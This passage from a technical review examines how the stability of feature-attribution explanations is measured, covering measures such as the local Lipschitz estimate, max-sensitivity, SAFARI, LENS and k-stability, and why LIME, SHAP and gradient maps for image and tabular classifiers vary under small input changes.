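| Training method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
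|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations throughout training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The large learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which made training roughly four times slower. The vision transformer became unstable at large learning rates, so its final layer needed a smaller one.

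The results show that training settings strongly affect how stable gradient maps are, but they are weaker evidence that the curvature of the class score is the reason. The maps here are gradients of the log-probability, whose second derivatives come partly from the softmax step at the end of the network and partly from the curvature of the class scores. The proof neglects the second part, which Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues analyse.

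This also affects the attack, which did not use softplus. In a ReLU network, its search could therefore follow only the softmax part and did not account for where the ReLUs switch. The search also took only 10 steps. A stronger search might find larger changes in all of these networks and could change their ranking.

For maps made from a transformer's attention weights, the paper finds that an attacker's ability to change the map depends on how concentrated the weights can become, more than on input curvature. Each patch's attention weights are normalised to be positive and sum to one, so if they always stay close to uniform, an attacker can change them only a little. Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread, and it is about 5.3 when attention is uniform over all the patches of ViT-B/16. At the highest learning rate, it fell to between 4.0 and 4.9, depending on the layer. The large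 learning rate that made gradient maps more stable thus gave an attacker more room to change the attention maps. Removing the normalisation allowed larger learning rates to stabilise the attention maps too, but the effect depended heavily on which activation function replaced it.

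## How the stability of an explanation is measured

A stability score depends on which altered inputs it covers, how it compares two maps, and whether it reports a typical change or the largest one. For example, the most stable network that Dombrowski and colleagues retrained had a map correlation of 0.84 under random noise, while the 2026 study of large learning rates reported a map distance of 0.10 under attack. Both results sound stable, but neither score can be converted into the other.

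### Change in the map per unit of change in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. For an input x with map I(x), it is

L(x) = max ‖I(x) − I(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x′ ranges over all inputs within a distance ε of x. A value of 0 means that the map is the same throughout the neighbourhood, as the gradient map of a linear model is. A high value means that at least one nearby input has a very different map.

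When the two-sensor alarm's readings are (0.51, 0.50), the nearest inputs with a different gradient lie just across the line x₁ = x₂, about 0.0071 away. The gradients on the two sides, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.41 apart, so the estimate is 1.41 / 0.0071 ≈ 200. At (0.501, 0.500) it is 2,000, and it grows without limit as the two readings get closer to each other. At (0.90, 0.10), with ε = 0.1, it is 0 because every input within that distance has the same gradient.

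The estimate depends on the scale of the scores, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe it as unitless. For gradient times input at (0.51, 0.50), it is only about 100 because the scores are about half as large, even though all the importance moves to the other sensor in both cases.

Many attribution methods are not differentiable, so they searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. They allowed 200 map computations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so the lower limit favours LIME and SHAP.

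For categorical data, such as defendants' records, a tiny change to a feature may make no sense. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore define a finite-sample version, which uses the same ratio but needs no search, because x′ ranges only over the other test examples within ε. Suppose the alarm's test set contains (0.51, 0.50), (0.50, 0.51) and (0.55, 0.45). For the first input, the second gives a ratio of 100 and the third gives 0, so the estimate is 100, half the true maximum. Without the second input, the estimate would be 0. A low value may therefore mean only that the input has few close neighbours in the test set.

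### The largest change within a fixed distance

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division:

SENS(x, r) = max ‖I(x) − I(x′)‖ over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation's scores within distance r of the input. It is at most r times the local Lipschitz estimate for the same neighbourhood, and it is finite whenever the scores are. For the alarm's gradient with r = 0.02, max-sensitivity is 1.41 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.501, 0.500), although the Lipschitz estimates there differ by a factor of ten. Max-sensitivity doesn't measure how close the worst input is, so it depends heavily on the choice of r. With r = 0.005, it is 0 at (0.51, 0.50).

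Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by drawing random inputs within the radius. Neither their formula nor the local Lipschitz estimate requires the predicted label to stay the same. A small change can flip the label, and the map then explains a different class. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value to one image, and the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it mislabelled 85%.

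### Change relative to what the model does

Two nearly identical inputs can take different routes through a network to the same label. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, argue that the attribution should then differ too, and that a stability score should take account of the model's behaviour. They define three ratios. Each has the same numerator, the relative change in the attribution,

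‖(I(x) − I(x′)) / I(x)‖

in which the division is feature by feature. Each takes the maximum over sampled inputs x′ that keep the predicted label, and high values mean instability. Only the denominator differs:

| Measure | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | ‖(x − x′) / x‖ |
| Relative representation stability | ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖, where h is the output of a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖, where S holds the class scores before softmax |

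A small constant replaces any denominator that gets too close to zero.

If an attack leaves the output unchanged, relative output stability becomes very large because its denominator falls to the small constant that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability can stay low under the same attack if the perturbation changes many hidden units. A high output score with a low representation score would suggest that the attribution followed a change inside the network that did not affect the output.

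Relative change makes methods with different scales comparable, but it gives great weight to features that hardly matter. A rise from 0.001 to 0.004 in a feature's score is a 300% change, while a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 in the most important feature's score is only a 50% change. Relative change is undefined for the second entry of the alarm's gradient, (1, 0), because it requires dividing by zero.

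Agarwal and colleagues compared gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigned importance at random. They used three tabular datasets (German credit applicants, US defendants and US census records), with a logistic regression and a small neural network for each. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 100 test rows per dataset. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, and they reported that its average lead over the other methods was 12.7%.

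The set-up may have helped SmoothGrad, because it used the same noise setting, 0.05, that generated the test perturbations. The charts plot logarithms, and it is unclear whether the 12.7% refers to these or to the scores themselves. Agarwal and colleagues also observe that relative input stability always had the lowest median, but this does not mean that explanations are more stable with respect to the input, because the three metrics' denominators have different scales.

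The paper also gives an upper bound on relative input stability: relative representation stability times a constant that includes ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖. The bound held in all the experiments, but it is not a theorem. Rearranging the paper's inequality gives the inverse ratio, ‖x‖/‖h(x)‖, and even the corrected bound can fail when a hidden unit's output is close to zero.

### Random noise and the worst case

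The largest change in an explanation across 50 noisy copies of an input underestimates the worst case. In the one-layer model from the section on curvature, the best choice of signs shifted the weighted sum for a 224×224 colour image almost 400 times as far as random signs did. Random sampling comes much closer to the worst case for a table with 20 columns, because there are far fewer directions to search.

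*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measures the stability of explanations on images with two procedures, one for the worst-case change in the explanation and one for the probability of a large change. Both treat the model as a black box, so they also work for LIME and SHAP.

The worst-case procedure is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image and gives each a fitness equal to the change in its map, made negative if the predicted label has changed. Fitter copies are more likely to become parents. Each pair of parents swaps a random half of its pixel values to produce two children, and the algorithm then alters some of the children's values at random, keeping them within the allowed distance. It repeats this for 500 rounds.

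Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with plain random sampling, using 500,000 samples for each. The table gives averages over 100 images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrities' faces (CelebA).

| Dataset | Max-sensitivity, random sampling | Max-sensitivity, genetic algorithm | Local Lipschitz, random sampling | Local Lipschitz, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
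| MNIST | 15 | 36 | 2.8 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 328 | 40 | 315 |
| CelebA | 11 | 192 | 3.6 | 66 |

Random sampling underestimated max-sensitivity by a factor of 2.4 on MNIST and 17 on CelebA. Its estimates for CIFAR-10 and CelebA were also much closer to its estimate for MNIST than they were with the search. An attack that follows gradients might find even larger changes in the explanation.

In most of its experiments, SAFARI defines the change in the map as 1 divided by the Pearson correlation. Taken literally, this definition fails when the correlation is negative. The alarm's swap has a correlation of −1, so its change is also −1, which is lower than the value of 1 for two identical maps.

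#### How likely a large change is

SAFARI also estimates how often instability would arise by accident, which the worst case does not show. This is the share of all perturbed images within the allowed distance that keep the label but have a map whose correlation with the original map is below 0.4. Plain sampling is impractical when this share is tiny. With N samples and a true share P, the squared relative error is (1 − P)/(PN), so a share of one in a million needs about 100 million samples for a relative error of 10%.

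Subset simulation, a method that engineers developed for estimating rare structural failures, splits the rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Draw N perturbed images at random and compute the map of each.
2. Keep the tenth whose maps changed most, and use the smallest change among them as a threshold.
3. Starting from the images kept, take random steps within the allowed region, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold, until there are N images again.
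4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches a correlation of 0.4.

If one image in ten passes at each of five thresholds, the probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

For MNIST, the probability averaged about 5 in a million, and Huang and colleagues report that subset simulation needed 15,000 samples where plain sampling would need 11 million. The sample counts are all multiples of 2,500, so they appear to leave out the 250 random steps behind each new image. Including these steps gives about 2.8 million map computations, roughly a quarter of what plain sampling would need. Even with these steps included, the advantage is much larger for rarer events, as on CelebA, where plain sampling would have needed about 10¹⁵ samples.

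Networks with similar worst cases can have very different probabilities of a low correlation. For ordinarily trained networks, the search found maps with an average correlation of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on CelebA, but the typical probability of a correlation below 0.4 was about 2% on MNIST and one in 2 billion on CelebA. The MNIST probability is also far higher than the 5 in a million from the other experiment, so these probabilities depend heavily on the images or the attribution method. They were averaged as logarithms, so a few images with extremely small probabilities can pull the average down.

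### No agreed threshold and no agreed ranking

Papers disagree on what score an explanation needs to count as stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value is ideal, and they use their estimate only to compare methods. Agarwal and colleagues, citing later work by Alvarez-Melis, want the ratio to be close to 1. That target is hard to defend because a linear model's gradient map scores 0, and for any gradient map, storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the ratio by 65,025. SAFARI's threshold of 0.4 is a rule of thumb from a guide to correlation coefficients in an emergency-medicine journal.

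The robustness score also depends on which perturbed inputs are used. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) argues that perturbed inputs resembling the training data give higher scores than random ones, which may be unlike anything the model has seen.

Different measures also rank explanation methods differently. On MNIST, SAFARI ranked DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as the most robust and guided backpropagation among the least robust. In the VGG-16 tests of Tamam and colleagues, however, guided backpropagation was the hardest method to steer.

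The same measure can rank attribution methods differently depending on how well the network is trained. Kiourti and colleagues trained two networks on each of three image datasets, one properly and one for only an epoch or two. They scored attribution methods by how far an image's map lay from the maps of nearby training images with the same predicted class. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients ranked last for the network with 84% accuracy but fourth for the one with 57%. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last.

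An alternative measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the saliency map of an input x and the maps of similar inputs. Similar inputs lie within a distance ρ of x, and their scores for the predicted class differ from x's by at most δ. A small generative network, trained separately for each image, produces these inputs. This measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for good and poor networks.

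Consistency alone does not make the ranking correct, since an alphabetical ranking would also be consistent. The condition on the output is also loose. In the printed examples δ is 5, and lowering one class score by 5 divides its odds against any other class by about 150. The loss function in the paper trains the generator to lower the score by at least δ, which is the opposite of what the definition requires.

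### A map that never changes

The map with the lowest possible max-sensitivity is one that is identical for every input, such as a bright spot in the middle of every photograph. The local Lipschitz estimate and the relative measures have the same flaw. Yeh and colleagues point this out themselves and pair max-sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness called infidelity:

INFD(x) = average of (δ · I(x) − (S(x) − S(x − δ)))²

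For a perturbation δ, the map I(x) predicts that the score will change by δ · I(x). Infidelity is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over perturbations large enough to remove information, such as blanking out a square of the image. A constant map would usually have high infidelity. Sarpong and Commey say that infidelity and max-sensitivity have become standard.

A more stable explanation can be less faithful. On ImageNet, the method that Yeh and colleagues built to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity of the seven they tested, 0.04 against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others. It also had the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33 against 0.41 to 1.16, so it was the least stable. Someone who chose by stability alone would have rejected the most faithful map. The method's lead in infidelity is partly due to the score using the same kind of perturbation as the method.

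SmoothGrad did better in the same experiments, cutting the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients on ImageNet from 0.93 to 0.48 without raising infidelity. Kiourti and colleagues, however, found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured as the correlation between the total importance of random sets of pixels and the fall in the score when those pixels are removed. So even when researchers add a faithfulness score, their assessment of SmoothGrad depends on which score they choose.

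### Top-k intersection and small shifts

Top-k intersection has a different weakness, its sensitivity to one-pixel shifts. To allow for small shifts, Kamath and colleagues propose a version called LENS, which is the share of the perturbed map's top k pixels that lie within w pixels, horizontally and vertically, of one of the original map's top k. When w = 0, LENS is the same as ordinary top-k intersection. Another variant first spreads out the top pixels by picking the most important pixel, excluding its neighbours, picking the most important remaining pixel, and so on.

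The table adds both versions to the overlaps from their noise test on ResNet-50, which used about 500 ImageNet photographs and k = 1,000:

| Map | Top-k intersection | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| Gradient times input | 33% | 78% | 87% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% | 84% |
| LRP | 10% | 25% | 75% |

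Most of the apparent damage from noise was therefore local movement, though much less so for LRP. On smaller images, top-k intersection for integrated gradients was higher to begin with, averaging 75% on handwritten digits and 54% on pictures of clothing, both with k = 100. Adding one fixed noise pattern to every digit lowered the average to 59%, which was more harmful than using fresh noise for each digit. On traffic signs and flowers, the fixed pattern was less harmful than fresh noise.

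The new measure is much easier to score well on by chance. If 1,000 pixels are scattered at random over a 224×224 image, the squares extending 3 pixels in every direction from them cover about 60% of it. Two unrelated speckled maps would therefore score about 60%, compared with 2% when pixels must match exactly. Spreading the pixels out raises the chance score further, while the clustering in real maps lowers it. Without a chance level for each map, it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 38% to 79% is genuine agreement.

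Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of saliency maps for flower photographs, one from the original image and one from a perturbed copy. They report that 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection. But they counted a response as agreeing with top-k intersection only when the participant preferred the original map. They counted every other answer, including a preference for the perturbed map, as agreeing with LENS. The survey is therefore weak evidence that LENS matches human perception.

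A version of Ghorbani and colleagues' attack rewritten to target LENS directly did less damage than the original, even as measured by LENS. High LENS scores under existing attacks may partly reflect the lack of a good attack on this measure.

### Rankings that change from run to run

LIME and SHAP usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Conti, Parafita and Brando (August 2026) measure this variation in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They run the method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover together. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap.

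An attribution is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are each separated from the next by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9. If two features' scores have bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation σ, their averages must be about 2.7σ apart to meet this threshold. If σ is 0.02, a feature that averages 0.40 is reliably ahead of one that averages 0.34, but not of one that averages 0.36.

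Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which scores features by looking for changes that would alter the prediction) and random scores on 50 rows from each of four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on every row from the customer-churn and diabetes datasets, 96% of rows for mobile-phone prices and 74% for heart disease. LIME was usually more k-stable than DiCE, and on the phone data random scores were at least as k-stable as DiCE on 82% of rows.

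SHAP scored perfectly on two tables because, with the number of samples it used there, its attributions were nearly identical in every run. As Conti and colleagues acknowledge, any deterministic method with distinct scores is perfectly k-stable, however unfaithful it is. The alarm's gradient would be perfectly k-stable at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), although the ranking reverses between them. A faithful method can also score poorly, because the scores of two features of nearly equal importance will overlap. The measure is useful for deciding how much to trust a single ranking, but it does not detect attribution fragility.

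### Another meaning of "stability"

Some papers use "stability" for a property that involves no change to the input's values. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a set of selected features and blank out everything else. The explanation is "hard stable" with radius r if restoring any r or fewer of the blanked-out features leaves the prediction unchanged. In their example, LIME selects enough patches of a sea turtle photograph for the network to recognise the turtle, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef".

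"Soft stability" replaces this all-or-nothing test with the stability rate, the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Jin and colleagues estimate this rate by sampling additions at random. By a standard inequality, an estimate from ln(2/a)/(2e²) samples is within e of the true rate with probability at least 1 − a. An error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence takes 150 samples, regardless of image size.

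An explanation can be stable under Jin and colleagues' definition and still change when the input changes slightly. At (0.51, 0.50), the alarm's gradient map selects the first sensor. The alarm sounds whether the second reading is set to zero or restored, so the stability rate is 100%. At (0.50, 0.51), the map selects the second sensor, and the stability rate is again 100%. Yet a change of 0.01 in each reading replaces one explanation with the other.

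## Instability of LIME, SHAP and other feature-removal methods

Curvature explains why gradient maps are fragile, but LIME, SHAP and occlusion do not use gradients. They remove parts of the input and score each part by how the model's output changes. In 2018 experiments, they were less stable than gradient methods, yet a 2023 theorem limits how fast their exact scores can change, regardless of the model's curvature. Both results can be true because the software used in practice differs from the exact methods in several ways.

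### From removed features to scores

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe a feature-removal method by how it removes a feature and how it turns the resulting predictions into scores. A model needs a value for every feature, so removing one means replacing it. Baseline removal uses a fixed value such as zero. Marginal removal averages the output over values from the whole dataset, and conditional removal averages it over values that fit the remaining features. If a patient is 190 cm tall and the removed feature is weight, marginal removal would draw weights from patients of any height, while conditional removal would draw them only from patients that tall.

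Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their values. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, so the score of feature i is the full output minus the output without i. SHAP also measures the effect of adding the feature to every smaller set:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, d is the number of features, and the weights add up to one. An image with 40 segments has about a trillion possible sets, so practical versions of SHAP use a random sample of them.

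LIME explains an image as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, typically about 40.
2. Draw random sets of segments to keep, and replace the rest.
3. Run the model on each altered image.
4. Give each altered image a weight that grows with the share of segments it keeps.
5. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the output from which segments are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

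LIME's popular implementation gives an altered input that keeps |S| of its d features a weight of exp(−(1 − √(|S|/d))²/σ²), with σ² = 0.25 for images. An image that keeps half of its segments has a weight of 0.71, so the weighting matters little. Lin and colleagues computed that, with 10 to 25 features, LIME at its default settings gives almost the same scores as the Banzhaf value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all sets of the other features, with equal weight on each set.

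In the two-sensor alarm, with zero as the baseline, the output at (0.51, 0.50) is 0.51 with both sensors or the first alone, 0.50 with the second alone and 0 with neither. SHAP gives the first sensor the average of its effect when added first (0.51) and when added second (0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01), which is 0.26. The second sensor gets the average of 0.50 and 0, which is 0.25.

| Method | Scores at (0.51, 0.50) | Scores at (0.50, 0.51) |
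|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SHAP | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) |
| LIME, all four sets, equal weights | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |

The perturbation completely reverses the gradient but moves each SHAP score by only 0.01. The ranking of the two sensors still reverses, so the top-1 intersection is zero for SHAP as well. Occlusion scores also move by only 0.01, but they are so small that, once scaled to sum to one, they flip from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the gradient does.

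### Where a change in the input enters

A perturbation can affect these scores by changing the model's outputs for the altered images. It can also change how the method defines or replaces features. LIME computes segments from the pixels, so a perturbed photograph may have different segments. For tabular data, LIME by default sorts each numerical feature into bins, and a small change can move a value into a different bin. Replacement values stay the same under baseline and marginal removal, but under conditional removal they depend on the remaining features, so they change with the input.

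The sampled neighbours are a separate matter, because they can differ between two runs on exactly the same input. (Someone can also build a model that hides its bias from LIME and SHAP, but that attack changes the model and leaves the input alone.)

### Noise between two runs on the same input

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) measured this noise by running LIME 100 times on the same input. They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to split it into six regions, with a different set of three features determining the label in each. They trained a random forest on the data, then recorded LIME's top three features in each run for one point per region. The top three could differ between runs on the same point.

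Their test also exposed a problem that more samples would not solve. In some regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separate the regions from each other and missed the ones that decide the label locally. For one such point, sampling ten times closer to the input recovered the right three features. The sampling width therefore affects whether LIME explains the label locally or the differences between regions, even without sampling noise.

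How much LIME's explanations vary between runs also depends on the data. For one document from a set of newsgroup posts, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. The selected features hardly varied across 50 runs on criminal defendants' records.

More samples reduce the noise, but slowly. Lin and colleagues give the number of random replacement values that is enough to estimate one v(S) to a chosen accuracy. If the output lies between −1 and 1, 738 draws are enough to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 74,000 are enough to keep it within 0.01. The error in a score also depends on how many sets the method samples.

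They also separated this noise from the effect of the input. For a logistic regression with four features, they plotted the largest change in the scores against the size of the perturbation. The line's value at zero perturbation is entirely noise, and its slope is the effect of the input. Taking more draws lowered the starting value and left the slope unchanged. With a fixed baseline, the starting value was zero because nothing was sampled.

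Much of the literature does not separate sensitivity to the input from sensitivity to the random seed. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a replacement for LIME, defines stability as robustness to both minor input noise and a new random seed. A method could fail for either reason, and the remedies differ. Fixing the seed makes every run on the same input identical, but it does not make the ranking more reliable, because another seed might have produced a different ranking.

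### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on two classifiers, using data with two features. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points.

They then trained random forests on standard tables from the public UCI repository and searched for the largest local Lipschitz estimate around each sampled test point. In one pair from the Boston housing data, extremely close inputs had considerably different explanations. This part of the study covered only LIME and SHAP, because the other methods need a network's gradients or activations. It shows that LIME and SHAP can be unstable, but not that they are less stable than gradient methods.

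Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit and tested a convolutional network trained on such digits. The predicted probability barely changed, but the maps from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. They then searched for the worst perturbation for each of 100 digits. The maps from all seven methods changed significantly, and LIME's changed most. They attributed LIME's result to its use of a few large segments, and concluded that methods that query the model on perturbed inputs are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

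In their best-known example, a ResNet classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308 and a nearly identical copy with probability 0.7307, yet the two gradient maps looked remarkably different. The example supports the general point that saliency maps are fragile, but it is not evidence against LIME or SHAP.

The local Lipschitz estimate also includes sampling noise that the change in input did not cause. Suppose that two LIME runs on an unchanged digit differ by 0.02. If the second run instead used a neighbour 0.01 away, and the change in input had no effect, the ratio would be 2. At a distance of 0.001 it would be 20. A search for the largest ratio will tend to find such close neighbours. The paper does not report how much LIME and SHAP varied on unchanged inputs, so some of their apparent disadvantage may be noise. However, the search was shorter for LIME and SHAP, which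 favoured them.

### LIME and SHAP under a stronger search

Huang and colleagues used the genetic algorithm and subset simulation from their SAFARI study to test LIME and SHAP on images. They gave each method 50, 200 or 500 altered images per explanation and recomputed the segments for every perturbed input.

The search reduced the correlation between the original and perturbed maps to 0.002 or less for both LIME and SHAP, on all three datasets and at every sample size. Gradient-based methods on an ordinary network gave low but higher values, 0.02 to 0.08. The tiny differences among the LIME and SHAP results are not meaningful, because the search maximises 1 divided by the correlation and so favours values just above zero over negative ones. A correlation of 0.00001 is no worse than 0.001, and neither rules out perturbations that would reverse the map.

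Huang and colleagues conclude that more samples do not make LIME and SHAP much more robust, which is true of the worst case but not always of random perturbations. For LIME on CelebA, a dataset of faces, the share of random perturbations that pushed the correlation below 0.4 fell from 31% with 50 samples to 0.4% with 500. For SHAP it stayed at around 1%. On handwritten digits the share was between 63% and 73% for both methods, whatever the number of samples.

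To find out why, they repeated the LIME test with 200 samples and kept the segments of the original image for every perturbed copy:

| Dataset | Lowest correlation found, new segments | Lowest correlation found, fixed segments | Random perturbations with correlation below 0.4, new segments | The same, fixed segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.00 | 0.36 | 69% | about 10⁻¹³ % |
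| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.3% | practically none |
| CelebA | 0.00 | 0.35 | 1.7% | practically none |

Segmentation accounts for nearly all of LIME's instability under random perturbations. When the segments stayed fixed, the model's response to these perturbations and any remaining sampling noise did not change LIME's map much. New segments affected the maps for digits most, probably because the perturbations were large, at least 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, and added texture to a plain black background, which the segmentation algorithm then divided differently.

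On CIFAR-10, holding the segments fixed did not improve the worst case. An attacker could still remove all correlation between the saliency maps, although a random perturbation would almost never do so. This instability must come from the model's outputs on the altered images or from sampling noise.

Tests like this are rare partly because they are slow. Computing 1,000 LIME maps for CelebA took 740 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for gradient times input. At that speed, the full 500-round genetic search would take more than four days for one photograph.

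### A limit set by the model's slope

Lin and colleagues assume that the model's output changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance between two inputs. A ReLU network has such an L even though its gradient jumps, because its output is continuous and its steepest slope is finite. Their result for exact scores follows in a few steps:

1. Take two inputs x and x′ and replace the same features in both with the same baseline values. The two altered inputs are no further apart than x and x′, so v(S) changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖.
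2. Marginal removal averages over replacements that do not depend on the input, and averaging cannot increase this limit.
3. A SHAP, Banzhaf or occlusion score is an average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Both terms can move by the full amount in opposite directions, so the score changes by at most 2L · ‖x − x′‖.
4. If each of d scores changes by at most that much, the Euclidean length of the total change is at most √d times as large.

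For baseline and marginal removal, therefore,

‖I(x) − I(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

For conditional removal, L + 2BM replaces L, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M is the fastest rate at which the distribution of the removed features can change as the remaining ones change. If the features are independent, M is zero. For two standardised features with a bell-shaped joint distribution, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M = 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and M = 5 at a correlation of 0.99. With outputs between −1 and 1, these add about 1.2 and 10 to L, respectively. When the correlation is perfect, the limit is infinite.

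The formula does not include curvature. Feature-removal scores are differences between outputs, so their stability depends on how fast the output changes, not on how fast its gradient changes. In the alarm example, L is 1 and the two inputs are 0.014 apart, so the SHAP scores can change by at most 0.04, and they change by 0.014. The gradient has no such limit and changes by 1.41.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for SHAP with removed features set to zero. In the p-norm, the scores change by at most 2 · d^(1/p) · L times the distance between the inputs. At p = 2 this is the same limit. The result does not require the model to be smooth everywhere. If the condition on L holds for at least a given share of nearby pairs of inputs, the limit on SHAP's scores holds for a similar share,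 provided that inputs with zeroed-out features are rare in the data.

Both groups tested whether smoother models have steadier scores. Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong, a weak and no constraint on its slopes, and explanations of nearby inputs were most alike for the most constrained network. However, they counted two inputs as nearby if they were closer than the median distance between training points. Half of all pairs meet that condition, so the experiment covers differences much larger than an attacker's perturbation. Lin and colleagues used weight decay on a tabular wine dataset and three image datasets, and stronger weight decay reduced the change in SHAP scores under input perturbation. Accuracy fell only slightly, except on Imagenette. Their perturbations pointed in random directions, so this experiment did not measure the worst case either.

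### How the limit fits the experiments

The theorem does not apply to the 2018 random forests. A forest's output stays constant until an input value crosses one of the forest's thresholds, and then it jumps. No finite L therefore exists, and exact SHAP scores can jump too.

The theorem also does not cover all of LIME. Lin and colleagues extend the limit to groups of pixels, replacing d with the number of groups, but only if both inputs have the same groups. Recomputing the segments breaks this condition, and the tests on digits and faces show how much that matters.

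For tables, the binning step has the same effect. Suppose a model has one feature, f(x) = x, and LIME divides the range from 0 to 1 into two bins at 0.5. LIME's linear model then uses only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. If the samples are spread evenly over the range, the average output is 0.75 in the upper bin and 0.25 in the lower one. The score is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 at x = 0.51 and −0.5 at x = 0.49. A change of 0.02 reverses the sign of the explanation, even though the model is linear and has zero curvature. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that binning rules out any guarantee for LIME on tables, however smooth the model. Binning also gives inputs that share all their bins the same explanation, however much they differ.

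Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem with a version of LIME that has no bins. It draws neighbours from a Gaussian distribution around the input and fits an ordinary linear model. They prove that with unlimited samples its scores equal SmoothGrad's, so their limit on SmoothGrad also applies to this version. In their experiments, the LIME version needed more samples than SmoothGrad to become stable.

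The failure on CIFAR-10 with fixed segments is harder to blame on the software, but it does not contradict the theorem, which is very weak at the size of ordinary image attacks. The usual attack moves a 224×224 colour image a distance of 12.2. If the output is a probability, the theorem excludes some possible changes at that distance only when L is below about 0.08. But L is at least 0.5 if changing every value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, a distance of about 1.5, can lower a class probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Lin and colleagues call their own limits overly conservative in many cases.

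The theorem also limits how much the scores can change, while Huang and colleagues measured correlation. As with occlusion in the alarm example, a small change can reorder small scores. An attacker also has to preserve only the prediction for the complete image, so the outputs for partly blanked images, which determine how SHAP and LIME divide the importance, can change. In the alarm example, the complete output stays at 0.51, but the output with the first sensor alone falls from 0.51 to 0.50, which is enough to change the ranking.

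### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, note that people still use LIME and SHAP widely in high-risk applications, although several studies have found that they are not robust. For neural networks trained on tabular data, they chose DeepLIFT instead, because it had been more consistent than other methods in preliminary experiments. They also built new attribution methods for random forests and for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples. To measure robustness, they made perturbed copies of each input by moving numerical values about 5% on average towards a typical example from a nearby cluster and occasionally swapping a categorical value. They discarded copies whose predicted label changed, then averaged the rank correlation between the input's explanation and those of the remaining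 copies. The nearest-neighbour explanations were the least robust on average. Each model had its own attribution method, so differences in the scores could come from the model or the method.

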